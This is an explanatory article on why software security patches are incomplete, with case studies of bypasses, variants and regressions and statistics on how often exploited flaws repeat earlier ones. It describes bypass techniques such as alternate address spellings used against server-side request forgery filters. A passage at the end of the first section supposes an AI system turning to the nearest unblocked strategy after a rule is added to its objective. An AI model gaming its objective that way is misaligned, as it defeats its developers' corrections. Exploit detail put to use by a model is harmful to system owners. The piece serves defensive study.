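# Variant attacks that bypass incomplete software security patches, and what they suggest about patching AI objectives

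## What makes a security patch incomplete?

An incomplete security patch is a repair to software or hardware that leaves an attacker able to exploit the original flaw or a close relative of it. Typically, someone reports an attack and the vendor ships a change that stops it, but a slightly altered attack then works because the change blocked the reported input without fixing the underlying mistake. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone described attackers who needed to change only a line or two of code. Whether a patch counts as complete depends on how one defines the flaw.

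### Flaws, attacks and repairs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, one as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a sample program or input that shows someone can trigger the vulnerability, and researchers normally include one when they report a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days for 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*.

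Publicly known vulnerabilities carry CVE identifiers, such as CVE-2020-0674, from an international register called the CVE Program. In principle, each identifier stands for one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. But when a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow the organisation that assigns identifiers to treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new identifier, or to keep using the old one. Under the same rules, two flaws should get separate identifiers if developers could fix them independently, and a single identifier if nobody is sure. It is therefore impossible to tell from five identifiers alone whether they stand for five unrelated mistakes or for one mistake that a vendor repaired badly four times.

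A patch, or fix, aims to remove a vulnerability, while a mitigation only makes it harder to exploit. Randomizing the layout of a program's memory, for instance, leaves the flaw in place but keeps the attacker from knowing which address to target. An attack that gets past a mitigation is therefore not evidence that a patch has failed. The CVE Program's rules discourage members from recording the bypass of an inherently imperfect mitigation as a separate vulnerability.

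A vulnerability's root cause is the underlying mistake that makes it possible, as distinct from any one way of triggering it. A variant is a vulnerability that shares its root cause, or its pattern of mistake, with an earlier one. A bug class consists of all vulnerabilities that come from the same type of mistake, but some writers define the type more broadly than others. Stone uses the term for a handful of flaws in one old Internet Explorer component, all of which involve variables that its memory manager fails to track. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of such mistakes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), uses types that occur in every kind of program.

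Two of those types are very common and account for most of the memory errors, which made up roughly 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted. In a buffer overflow, a program reads or writes outside a block of memory (a buffer) that it has set aside. According to CISA and FBI's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), this can corrupt data, expose secrets, crash the program, or let an attacker run their own code on the machine. In a use-after-free, a program gives back a piece of memory but later uses the old address. As MITRE's *CWE-416* explains, the memory may hold other data by then, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program.

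### Correct, comprehensive and complete

In February 2021, Stone, who works at Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, distinguished between correct and comprehensive patches. A correct patch fixes the flaw so that nobody can exploit it any more, while a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants. Stone calls a patch complete only if it is both.

A patch can be correct but not comprehensive, or the reverse. Suppose a program copies a picture into a buffer without checking the picture's size, and the routine that makes thumbnails has the same flaw. A developer who adds a sound size check to the main routine but forgets the thumbnail routine has written a correct patch that is not comprehensive. Another developer might add a check to both routines that rejects sizes above a limit but lets negative sizes through. That patch is comprehensive but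 not correct. Stone (2022) describes a real patch to Apple's iOS that similarly checked for a maximum but not a minimum.

In Stone's experience, vendors often block only the path that the proof of concept takes. Gu, Barr and colleagues describe a habit that leads to such patches in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, a 2010 study of ordinary software bugs. The programmer reruns the program on the input from the bug report, sees no error, and moves on. A patch that only checks for that particular input passes this test, just as a repair of the root cause would. The researchers found that bad fixes made up about 9% of the 31,201 bugs in the Apache project's database, a figure they think is too low, and most of those bugs had no attacker probing for what the fix had missed. In *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2021) also reports Stone's suggestion that security teams with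 little time and skewed incentives check the specific flaw and leave the larger problem alone.

### Bypasses, variants and regressions

People in the field often use "variant" for any attack that resembles an old one. Stone's 2022 tally is similarly broad and includes flaws that a vendor had fixed and then accidentally reintroduced. This loose usage groups together failures that need different remedies.

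A bypass is an attack that still works after a patch because it reaches the same flaw, in the same place, by a route the patch doesn't check. To stop it, developers have to change the patch itself, preferably by moving the repair closer to the root cause.

A variant elsewhere in the code is a separate flaw that repeats the same mistake in a part of the program the patch never touched, like the thumbnail routine. The original patch may be correct for the code it changed. *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes* (Kim, Sinha and colleagues, 2010) studies a related case in Java programs, where an invalid value arises at one point and flows to others. If a developer guards only one of the places that use the value, the bug remains in the rest. Searching the remaining code, and any other product that copied it, helps find these flaws.

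A regression occurs when a later change undoes a fix and the vulnerability returns. The patch may have been complete when the vendor shipped it. Stone gives the example of a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and reopened in 2016. Developers usually guard against this with a regression test, which automatically reruns the original proof-of-concept attack after every change to the code. The test is quite good at catching the removal of a patch, but passing it is poor evidence that the patch is complete.

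### What the patch leaves over

Let V be the set of all inputs, program paths, and sequences of events that trigger the root cause, and let B be the set of everything the patch blocks. The attacker can still use V minus B, the triggers that the patch doesn't block, so a patch is complete if V minus B is empty. A bypass is a member of V minus B, and so is a variant elsewhere in the code if V is defined broadly enough to include every instance of the same mistake. In a regression, B covers V at first but later shrinks.

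Gu and colleagues give the idea a formal version. They model a program as a function from inputs to outputs, and a bug as the failure of an assertion, a condition that ought to hold when the program runs. V is then the set of inputs on which the buggy program violates the assertion. The coverage of a fix is the part of V on which the repaired program satisfies it. They also define the disruption of a fix, meaning the inputs outside V on which the repaired program now misbehaves. An ideal fix has full coverage and no disruption. Fix f is at least as good as fix g if

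cov(g) ⊆ cov(f) and D(f) ⊆ D(g),

where cov stands for coverage and D for disruption. Many pairs of fixes have no ranking under this rule. A filter that stops more attacks than its rival, and also turns away more honest users, is neither better nor worse.

Nobody can list all of V for a program of any significant size. Calculating it exactly would require tracing backwards from the failure along every path through the program, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches. Gu and colleagues consider only paths close to the one the reported input took. Every input this finds triggers the bug, but it probably misses some. A developer working from a bug report usually knows only one member of V.

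### A filter and ten spellings

An invented example shows how the remainder behaves. A website lets users supply the address of a picture, which the site's server then fetches. The server also hosts a private control page at 127.0.0.1, an address that can be reached only from the machine itself. A user who asks the server to fetch a "picture" from 127.0.0.1 therefore gets the control page. Suppose the server's network software accepts ten spellings of that address, so that V has ten members: 127.0.0.1, localhost, the short form 127.1, the decimal number 2130706433, the hexadecimal 0x7f000001, and five others.

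The developer receives a report that uses 127.0.0.1 and writes a filter that refuses this spelling, along with localhost and 127.1. Seven other spellings still get through, and the developer adds to the list as more reports arrive.

| Repair | Spellings blocked | Spellings left | Average tries to get in | Most tries to get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 3 entries | 3 | 7 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Filter with 7 entries | 7 | 3 | 2.8 | 8 |
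| Filter with 9 entries | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Check on the resolved address | 10 | 0 | no way in | no way in |

The averages assume an attacker who tries the spellings in random order without repeating any. If k of the n spellings remain open, the expected number of tries is (n + 1)/(k + 1). Raising coverage from 30% to 90% only increases the attacker's work from one or two tries to five or six, which a script gets through in about a second. Nearly all of the protection comes from blocking the last member of V.

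The filter is a blocklist, which blocks the listed inputs and accepts the rest. MITRE's *CWE-184*, the catalogue's entry on incomplete blocklists, warns that a character has too many possible encodings for a list to catch them all, and that developers may use a list as a quick fix instead of addressing the root cause. Its examples include a filter that strips "script" from web input only when it is in lower case, and another that blocks "http" and "https" links but not "ftp".

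A better repair has the server resolve whatever the user typed into the numerical address it is about to contact, then compare that number with the forbidden one before connecting. All ten spellings resolve to the same number, so one comparison covers V, including spellings the developer has never heard of. The filter failed because it tested the text, while the network software used the number.

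This repair is complete only if the server connects to the same IP address it checked. If the server looks up a name a second time, whoever controls that name can supply a harmless address for the check and 127.0.0.1 for the connection, so V minus B is no longer empty. The check must also cover every feature that fetches URLs; otherwise, the patch is correct but not comprehensive.

The discussion so far has treated the flaw as "users can reach the control page", but one could equally say that the root cause is letting strangers choose where the server connects. V then contains every private machine on the company's network, and a check for one number blocks only a small part of it. The natural repair for this larger V is an allowlist, which accepts listed inputs and refuses the rest. For example, the server might fetch pictures only from five hosts that the developer has approved. New spellings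 then don't help the attacker, but honest users who keep their pictures on a sixth host are also refused, which is what Gu and colleagues call disruption. MITRE still recommends allowlists, and recommends blocklists only for detecting suspicious activity.

Incomplete patches interest AI safety researchers because developers sometimes repair AI systems in a similar way. After seeing a system do something bad, they add a rule or penalty to its objective (the measure it works to maximise). The rule may leave some bad options unblocked, like the remainder V minus B, and the system may then turn to the option most like the forbidden one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* calls this problem foreseeable.

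## How does a fixed flaw come back?

Fixed flaws come back in about five ways. A patch may close one path to the flaw but leave its cause in place, or repair one piece of code while the same mistake remains in similar code. It may add a check that tests the wrong thing, or block a list of bad inputs but miss an equivalent one. Developers also sometimes undo a complete patch by accident years later. Several real cases fit more than one of these descriptions, including a 2026 case involving a network switch, where outsiders still disagree about whether the vendor's patch addressed the flaw that attackers were using.

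### One path closed, the cause left in place

Between December 2018 and April 2020 Microsoft patched the same type of mistake in Internet Explorer five times. The mistake was in JScript, the browser's old engine for running the scripts in web pages. Scripts create objects constantly, and the engine's garbage collector frees the memory of objects that a script can no longer reach. It works from a list of variables that it tracks:

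```
to collect garbage:
    mark every object that a tracked variable leads to
    free every object without a mark
```

If a variable is missing from the list, the collector frees an object that the script still holds, and the next use of that variable is a use-after-free. The missing variables appeared around callbacks, which are functions that a script hands to the engine to run in the middle of a built-in operation such as sorting a list. Inside a callback, a script can force a garbage collection while the operation is still running.

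| Flaw | Came to light | Variable the collector did not track | Operation that ran the callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653 | December 2018 | the object the function was working on | testing an object's ancestry |
| CVE-2019-1367 | September 2019 | the array of the function's arguments | sorting |
| CVE-2019-1429 | November 2019 | the same array | sorting again, and conversion to text |
| CVE-2020-0674 | January 2020 | the same arguments, under their own names | sorting |
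| CVE-2020-0968 | April 2020 | a temporary piece of text | adding two objects |

Stone shows that the proof of concept for CVE-2019-1367 still worked on a machine with the September 2019 patch. Microsoft's November patch stopped it, along with a variant that used text conversion instead of sorting. But a script can refer to an argument either by its place in the array or by its name, and the November patch dealt only with the array. An attacker needed to change only a few lines to exploit the remaining gap, CVE-2020-0674. After Microsoft fixed that, a fifth flaw of the same type remained, which didn't involve arguments. Microsoft listed it as exploited, then withdrew the label a day later.

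In her review of 2019's zero-days, Stone notes that her colleague Ivan Fratric had found several instances of the pattern in January 2018, eleven months before the first known attack. Google's Threat Analysis Group attributes the four exploited flaws to a single attacker, who used the same exploitation method each time. Fixing the root cause would have meant making the garbage collector track every variable that a script can touch during a callback, whichever operation started the callback. Stone argues that a comprehensive fix would have made the attacker work harder or find a new flaw. Nobody can test that now, but an attacker who relied on one method for over a year probably found it easier than the alternatives.

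Microsoft made a smaller version of the same error in splwow64, a helper program that Windows starts whenever a 32-bit application prints. The helper has more privileges than Internet Explorer, and Internet Explorer can send it messages. An attacker who has taken over the browser can therefore use a flaw in the helper to get past the browser's restrictions.

CVE-2019-0880 lay in how the helper handled messages of type 0x75. The helper read three values from the message (where to copy from, where to copy to, and how much) and made the copy without checking the addresses, so the sender could overwrite memory in a more privileged program. CVE-2020-0986, which attackers exploited the next year, worked the same way with message type 0x6D. The message differed only in its type and in the positions of the three values. The code for 0x6D limited the copy to 131,070 bytes, but the sender could still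 choose both addresses.

Microsoft's June 2020 patch for the second flaw replaced the addresses in the message with offsets, meaning distances from a fixed starting point. A sender who can choose any distance can still reach memory outside the message. Stone sent Microsoft a working trigger in September, and in January 2021 the company shipped a patch that tests what matters:

```
before any copy that a message asks for:
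    work out which memory the copy would read and write
    if all of it lies inside the message's own buffer: copy
    otherwise: refuse
```

The rule says nothing about message types or about how the sender expresses an address, so changing either no longer helps.

### The same mistake in similar code

Linux supports dozens of filesystems, the pieces of code that organise stored files, and each has its own version of routines that do much the same job. Developers therefore have many chances to fix a mistake in one filesystem and miss it in another.

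CVE-2016-7097 was a flaw in how the Linux kernel handled the set-group-ID bit, which makes a program run with the privileges of its file's group, no matter who starts it. The kernel normally clears this bit when a user outside the group changes the file's permissions. But when such a user changed them by setting an access control list, a more detailed statement of who may do what, the kernel left the bit set, so a local user could gain the group's privileges.

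The developers wrote the missing step once, as a shared function, and changed one filesystem after another to call it:

```
when a user sets an access control list on a file:
    work out the new permissions
    if the user is outside the file's group and has no special privilege:
        clear the set-group-ID bit
```

They covered ext4, XFS, Btrfs and others, but missed tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory and sets access control lists through a separate general-purpose routine. The omission became CVE-2017-5551, whose public record attributes it to the incomplete fix for CVE-2016-7097. A January 2017 patch added the same call to that routine. In Stone's terms, the first patch was correct but not comprehensive. It also depended on someone listing every place that needed the new function, and people easily miss items when compiling such a list.

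Sometimes a researcher reports a closely related bug well before the attack. In September 2019 Man Yue Mo, a researcher at the code-analysis company Semmle, reported a use-after-free in the part of Chrome for Android that plays copy-protected audio. One component kept the address of an object after the decryption module that owned it was gone. Seven months later someone reported attacks on CVE-2020-6572, in which a neighbouring component kept the address of the same kind of object for the same reason. Stone considers the two essentially the same bug. Another researcher, Guang Gong, had reported a related flaw in August 2019, and people commenting in Chrome's issue tracker had twice said that the code needed a closer look.

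Similar code can also belong to different companies. Around the 1990s, Apple and Microsoft both copied Adobe's font software and then developed their copies separately. In November 2014 Microsoft received a report that one font instruction, which takes a number n and then n further values, mishandled a negative n and let a font read and write memory it shouldn't. In 2020 attackers exploited a different instruction in Apple's copy that mishandled a negative n in the same way. Stone doubts that anyone could have expected Apple to catch this, since the two copies no longer had a common owner to pass fixes along. That seems fair, but iPhone users were still exposed. An attacker who read about the Microsoft flaw could look for it in Apple's code, while nobody at either company was assigned to do so.

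### A check that tests the wrong thing

Chrome uses FreeType, a free software library that draws text. Some fonts contain PNG images, and in 2014 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero reported that a large image could make FreeType miscalculate how much memory it needed. The result of a multiplication was too big for its variable and wrapped round to a small number, so the buffer was too small and the image overflowed it. FreeType's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2014-9665, by rejecting images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high.

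The limit was sensible, but the developers applied it one step too late. A PNG file stores its width and height as 32-bit numbers. FreeType cut each down to 16 bits, and only then compared it with the limit:

```
2014:  short_width = last 16 bits of the width in the file
       if short_width > 32767: refuse the image
       set aside memory for short_width
       read the image at its full width

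2020:  if the width in the file > 32767: refuse the image
       short_width = last 16 bits of the width in the file
       set aside memory for short_width
       read the image at its full width
```

If an image is 65,636 pixels wide, the last 16 bits of its width give 100, because 65,636 is 65,536 plus 100. Under the 2014 code, 100 passes the check, and FreeType sets aside 400 bytes for each row, at four bytes a pixel, but then reads in rows of 262,544 bytes. By October 2020, attackers were exploiting this flaw, CVE-2020-15999, against Chrome. The fix kept the same limit but moved the check above the line that shortens the width to 16 bits. Stone points out that the same placement in 2014 would have prevented both flaws.

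In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in IOMobileFrameBuffer, an iOS component that handles the screen. Apple's patch, mentioned earlier, set a maximum but no minimum. Attackers then exploited a variant, CVE-2022-22587, through the missing lower bound, and Stone had listed it by June 2022.

The Linux filesystem XFS had a similar gap, which its developers closed by changing a variable's type. XFS stores a count of the entries in each access control list on disk. To stop a damaged disk from crashing the kernel, the developers had added a check that rejected any count above 25. But the kernel read the count as a signed integer, so a malformed disk image could pass the check with a negative count such as −1. The kernel then used that count to calculate how much memory it needed, and could write outside the memory it had set aside. The fix for this flaw, CVE-2012-0038, makes the variable unsigned,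 so the 32 bits that were read as −1 are now read as 4,294,967,295, which the existing check rejects.

A check can also come too late to be of any use, as happened in 2026 with Zyxel's GS1900 network switches. Administrators manage these switches through a web page, and the program behind it stores each request's parameters in a fixed area with room for 140. According to The Hacker News' *Zyxel GS1900 Patch Fails to Block Zero-Day Exploit Allowing Root Command Execution* (2026), the program never checked how large a parameter was, and it did not check how many it had stored until June 2026. The check added that month did not block the attackers' exploit, which used an oversized final parameter to overwrite the program's count of parameters, so that the program put the next one outside the area. An attacker could then run commands on the switch without ever logging in.

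Zyxel released new firmware in June for a flaw in this program, CVE-2026-7273, which Zyxel described as a stack-based buffer overflow. The new firmware did contain an additional check. But as Mascellino (2026), in *Zyxel Switch Patch Missed Flaw Behind Wave of Attacks*, reports, the check ran only after the unsafe copy had taken place. A sound routine does things in the other order:

```
before storing a parameter:
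    if no slot is free, or the parameter is larger than a slot: refuse
    copy the parameter into the slot
```

The firmware security company Binarly discovered the failure after finding the exploit in an open directory on a server that the attacker's malware used. On 28 September Binarly confirmed that the exploit worked on all ten firmware releases that carried the June fix. A week earlier GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attack traffic, had reported the theft of data from 996 of these switches in 48 countries. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded by giving federal agencies three days to install the June firmware, which would not have stopped the exploit. Zyxel issued another fix in October under a new identifier, CVE-2026-107441.

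Binarly offers two explanations. Zyxel may have got the June patch wrong, along with its published description and severity score. Or the attackers may never have used CVE-2026-7273, and CISA linked the attacks to the wrong flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)*, accepts the second explanation and writes that the June patch fixed a different bug. The first seems at least as likely, because the June firmware began counting the parameters whose storage the exploit overruns, which would be an odd coincidence if Zyxel had meant to fix a different bug. The official descriptions don't settle the matter, because Zyxel called the second flaw an out-of-bounds write, and a stack-based buffer overflow is one kind of out-of-bounds write. It is also unknown whether any of the 996 switches had the June firmware when the attacker reached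 them.

### A blocklist that misses an equivalent form

Roundcube is a free webmail program whose developers spent much of 2026 repairing a filter like the one in the invented picture-fetching example. An HTML email can link to a stylesheet, a file that sets fonts and colours, and Roundcube's server fetches that file for the reader. In March, Georgios Tsimpidas reported that such a link could point to a machine on the server's own local network (*Security updates 1.7-rc5, 1.6.14 and 1.5.14 released*, 2026). Anyone able to send an email could exploit this flaw, which is a type called server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

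The developers blocked links to private addresses. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the check missed domain names that resolve to those addresses and other ways of writing the addresses themselves. Those gaps led to three more CVEs, in May, July and August, before they were closed. The entry *CVE-2026-48843* (2026) in the public database OSV attributes the May flaw to the insufficient fix for the original, CVE-2026-35540. The official description from July, reproduced by Acunetix, cites insufficient fixes for both earlier flaws.

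The August round addressed different kinds of remaining gaps. According to Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.18 and 1.7.3 released* (2026), the filter had left out two ranges of addresses, one that internet providers share among customers and one that works only on the local network segment. Those ranges are easy to add to a list. The same release dealt with nip.io and sslip.io, public services that let anyone write a numerical address as part of a domain name. A filter that checks only the text would treat 10.0.0.1.nip.io as an ordinary website, but the name resolves to the private address 10.0.0.1. Blocking these two services by name would still let through any other domain whose owner points it at a private address.

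Even then the list had gaps. In September Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.19 and 1.7.4 released* (2026) reported two more bypasses. One added a full stop to the end of a hostname, which network software treats as the same name. The other wrote an ordinary address in hexadecimal inside the newer IPv6 format. By then Roundcube had fixed the filter in five of its 2026 releases, counting the original fix, and different people had reported most of the gaps.

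PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, observes that programming frameworks now protect developers by default against most of the common web attacks, with SSRF as the major exception. Developers have to build their own SSRF defence, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness when the usual result is "reasonable-looking protections that fail on a single edge case". PentesterLab's founder repeatedly sees two mistakes. Some developers check the first address but let the server follow a redirect to a second one that nobody checks. Others look up a hostname twice, as in the picture-fetching example.

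PentesterLab knows of one repair that closes the second gap. The developers of Indico, a program for organising events, made the server reuse the result of its first lookup for the rest of the request, so the check and the connection always use the same number. PentesterLab admires the idea but finds the code too complicated.

### A later change that undoes the fix

In 2013 the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, did almost everything right in handling a flaw that involved the browser's record of visited pages. Each entry in that record can hold an object with saved data. WebKit keeps a reference count for the object, which is a tally of how many parts of the program are using it, and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero.

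A web page's script could request the current entry's saved data, and WebKit would start unpacking it without first adding one to the tally. Unpacking could run other code from the page. If that code replaced the entry, the tally fell to zero and WebKit freed the object, then kept unpacking from memory that was no longer valid.

The patch for this flaw was complete by Stone's definition. Sergei Glazunov, who later joined Project Zero, had reported one path to the flaw. The developers looked for others and changed every function that unpacked the data so that it kept the tally raised while it ran. One of these functions was loadInSameDocument, which handles jumps within a single page and was not in Glazunov's report. The developers also stopped pages from running code during unpacking, wrote a regression test, and explained the flaw in the notes to their change.

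Stone (2022) uses WebKit's records to trace the flaw's return through two later clean-ups. In October 2016, a developer who was modernising how WebKit reports errors also changed a function in the history code so that it handed over the object's bare address without changing the tally. Stone could find no reason for this. In December, another large clean-up reached loadInSameDocument. Every caller now seemed to pass this function either a bare address or nothing, so the developer responsible concluded that it didn't need to keep the tally up and removed that protection.

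Both changes were very large, though neither looks reckless. The October change added 900 lines and deleted 1,225 across 40 files, and the December change added 1,336 and deleted 1,325 across 95 files. Stone thinks it is untenable to expect any author or reviewer to work out the security implications of every line in changes of that size.

The regression test missed the flaw's return because it followed the path in the original report, where the other 2013 protections still held, and never reached loadInSameDocument. When Stone ran the 80 tests in WebKit's history folder, only five reached that function. A jump within a page also moves the keyboard focus, and a page can run code when that happens. This gave attackers a new chance to replace the entry and free the object. Apple restored the protection in January 2022, after attackers had exploited the flaw, now labeled CVE-2022-22620. The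 flaw had been open again for five years, and nobody knows how long attackers had been using it.

Microsoft also fixed and then reopened a Windows flaw known as PetitPotam, which is on Stone's list for the first half of 2022. To catch the WebKit regression, the 2013 developers would have needed a test for every function they had changed, and even then someone would have had to foresee that moving the keyboard focus could run a page's code.

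### Why competent engineers ship narrow fixes

Vendors rarely explain publicly why a patch was too narrow, so most explanations come from outsiders who study the code. Stone says hers rest on assumptions about how modern software teams work. She lists old code, reviewers who must respond quickly, and employers who give little credit for security work or for tidying up code.

Time pressure is the easiest of these to defend. While attackers are using a flaw, each day a developer spends looking for related flaws leaves users unprotected for another day. Stone acknowledges that speed and completeness can conflict. Releasing a quick, narrow patch and then a thorough one is a reasonable policy, provided the second arrives before the next attack. Microsoft took four months to produce the better patch for splwow64, even after Stone had sent it a working trigger.

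A flaw can also come back because the bug report described it imprecisely. PentesterLab gives the example of Vvveb, a website builder with a filter meant to keep users out of folders they shouldn't see. A researcher got past the filter with a null byte (a character whose numerical value is zero) and reported the flaw as a null-byte problem. The real mistake was that the filter went over the text only once, so removing one forbidden piece could leave another behind, and many other characters also exposed this. The developer blocked the null byte, which stopped the researcher's example from working but left the vulnerability in place. According to PentesterLab, a precise description of the root cause would have produced a real fix.

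Few people have much reason to catch such a mistake afterwards. Stone complains that researchers often report a flaw and never look at the patch. PentesterLab's founder does check patches, but says he is rarely thanked for reporting a bypass, let alone given a separate CVE for it.

Engineers may also choose narrow fixes because they fear breaking something. The evidence for this is less direct, but many of the thorough repairs would have caused visible disruption. Microsoft could have ended the JScript series by switching off the old engine, but that would have broken any pages that still depended on it. Internet Explorer was in Windows 10 only for backwards compatibility. Roundcube could refuse all remote stylesheets, but much legitimate email would then look wrong. Engineers who choose the narrow fix may be making the same trade between coverage and disruption that Gu and colleagues describe,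 except that complaints about disruption arrive on the day of release.

A broader fix can also introduce a new vulnerability. Chrome's script engine speeds up loops by predicting what kind of number the loop's counter will hold. In 2019, researchers Soyeon Park and Wen Xu reported that the prediction failed when a loop added plus infinity to minus infinity, because the result is not a number. Chrome's first patch tested for this using the counter's starting value and the size of its step, but it missed cases where a script changed the step while the loop was running. The second patch, in 2020, was more cautious and abandoned the prediction whenever the step might be infinite. According to Stone, it also introduced a new vulnerability that gave attackers more ways to confuse the engine.

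## How often are exploited flaws variants of old ones?

Between a quarter and a half of the zero-days that Google's researchers recorded in 2020 and 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. Researchers who start from the fixes instead of the attacks get much lower figures, mostly between 3 and 7% of fixes. Both results can be true because attackers don't choose flaws at random. In 2026, the share of open-source fixes soon reported as broken rose about eightfold, probably more because people checked harder than because patches got worse.

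### Zero-days that attackers used

Project Zero keeps a list of publicly disclosed zero-days that attackers were caught using. Stone compared each of the 24 listed for 2020 with flaws that were already known, and found that six (25%) were closely related to an earlier flaw. The most doubtful of the six is CVE-2020-6820, a use-after-free in Firefox. Mozilla announced that attackers had exploited it, but Stone doubts this because she knows of nobody who can trigger it without shutting down the program under attack. Excluding it leaves 5 of 23, or 22%.

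By 15 June 2022, Stone had counted 18 zero-days for the year and judged at least nine of them (50%) to be variants. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. According to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), 17 of the 41 zero-days in the whole year (41%) were variants, and more than a fifth of the 41 were variants of zero-days from 2020 or 2021. If the 17 include Stone's nine, then eight of the remaining 23 zero-days (35%) were variants, so the share was higher in the first five and a half months than in the rest of the year.

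The rise from 25% to 41% may not be a trend. Four more variants in 2020 would have closed the gap, and chance can easily produce a difference of that size. Google does not seem to have published a variant share for any later year, although it still counts zero-days. Charrier and colleagues report 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025.

Even the total number of zero-days for 2022 is unsettled. The security firm Mandiant counted 55 and expected its figures to change as investigators uncovered old incidents. By 2025, Google's count for 2022 had reached 63, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). If those 63 include the original 41, the share of variants could range from 27%, if none of the 22 additions were variants, to 62%, if all of them were.

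The share also depends on what counts as a variant. Two of Stone's nine for early 2022, the WebKit and PetitPotam flaws, are regressions. Without them the share is 7 of 18, or 39%. She describes three others, in Windows, Chrome and iOS, as cases where the earlier patch didn't fix the root cause or checked only one bound. Counting only those three gives 17%, but she doesn't sort all nine this way, so the strict count may be higher.

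All these figures leave out undetected attacks. Attackers who reuse an old pattern may get caught more often because defenders already know what to look for, which would inflate the share of variants. Much does go undetected. For example, nobody publicly reported a zero-click exploit (one that needs no action from the victim) in 2022, yet Stone noted that security experts knew of several attackers using them, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* (2023).

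### Security fixes in general

The best-known estimate of how often security fixes are incomplete comes from Li and Paxson (2017), *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. They examined 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in open-source projects, which they found through a US government database as of December 2016. They searched each project's history for later changes whose description mentioned the same CVE or the original fix, and found 682 CVEs with more than one change. They excluded 242 whose changes all came within 24 hours, which suggested that developers had split one fix into pieces. They drew 50 of the remaining 440 at random and examined the fixes by hand. In 26 of the 50, the first fix had not fully closed the vulnerability.

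Scaled up, the sample suggests that about 229 of the 3,094 CVEs, or 7%, had incomplete fixes. With a sample of 50, sampling error alone gives a range of about 5.5% to 9%. The estimate is also biased low, because the search missed cases where developers repaired an old fix without mentioning it. The typical incomplete fix in the sample stayed incomplete for half a year. Li and Paxson also estimated that about 5% of fixes introduced a new error, but they could not tell whether security fixes fail more or less often than fixes for ordinary bugs.

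Many developers repair old fixes without saying so. In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) used a program they wrote to look for later changes to the same lines of the same function, however the developer described them. They ran it on 8,100 patches from the same database, collected up to March 2023, and checked the results by hand. Developers had later supplemented 476 of the patches (5.9%), including 239 (3% of the total) where the supplement dealt with a security problem. Most of the other supplements tidied the code or fixed something that no longer compiled.

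The 3% excludes cases that public databases already described as an incomplete fix and its follow-up, so the full share is higher. Of the 354 supplements that mattered for security, 309 had no public database entry linking them to the patch they completed. A user who installed the first patch and relied on the database would have thought the flaw was fixed. The share varies widely between projects. The Linux kernel, the remote-desktop program rdesktop and the image library ImageMagick account for 332 of the 476 patches.

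Counts based on the databases alone miss these unannounced repairs. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected every CVE published by May 2025 and found 25,113 with open-source patches. Of these, 1,646 listed more than one patch, and three researchers classified each of them by hand. They judged the first fix incomplete in 641 cases, or 2.6% of the 25,113. About half of the 1,646 had several patches because developers fixed the same flaw in other versions of the program or in other projects.

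The 2.6% figure misses some incomplete fixes. Qi and colleagues could recognise an incomplete fix only if someone had added the later patch to the original CVE's entry. When the remaining flaw gets its own identifier, as the CVE rules allow, their method counts two flaws that each needed one patch. Li and Paxson had a similar problem. They found several changes for 11.5% of CVEs using the database alone, and for 22% after searching the projects' own histories.

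The 2.6% is also too high by Li and Paxson's standard, though. Qi and colleagues give the time between the first and last patch for 518 of the incomplete fixes, and for 336 of those, the last patch came within a day of the first. Li and Paxson would have excluded most of these 336, counting each as a single fix made in several patches. Without them, the share is about 1%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched much more narrowly in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*. They looked through 17 vulnerability databases and mailing lists for Linux kernel entries that contained the word "incomplete" or "incorrect", and had found 26 cases when they finished in August 2022. In 11 of these, developers had repaired only part of what was affected, and in the other 15 they had repaired it wrongly or introduced a new flaw. The 26 cases were about 1% of the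 more than 2,650 kernel CVEs at the time, but that percentage only measures how often public entries use those words. In the same kernel, Woo and colleagues found 152 patches that developers had later supplemented, though not always for security.

Liu and colleagues also cite Li and Paxson for the claim that 12% of security fixes are incomplete. Liu and colleagues seem to have added the 7% of fixes that left a flaw open to the 5% that introduced a new error. Four of the 50 sampled cases had both problems, so the combined figure should be about 11%. It also includes fixes that closed the flaw but introduced a new error, which wouldn't usually be called incomplete.

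The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, buys newly discovered bugs from independent researchers. In 2022 it estimated that 10 to 20% of the bugs it bought came from faulty or incomplete patches. This is probably higher than the share of all patches that are faulty or incomplete, because the researchers choose where to look and can see from a recent patch where a mistake has already occurred.

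### Why 2.6% and 50% can both be right

| Source | Counted among | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, first half of 2022 | 18 detected zero-days | variants of patched flaws, including regressions | at least 50% |
| Google, 2022 | 41 detected zero-days | variants of reported flaws | 41% |
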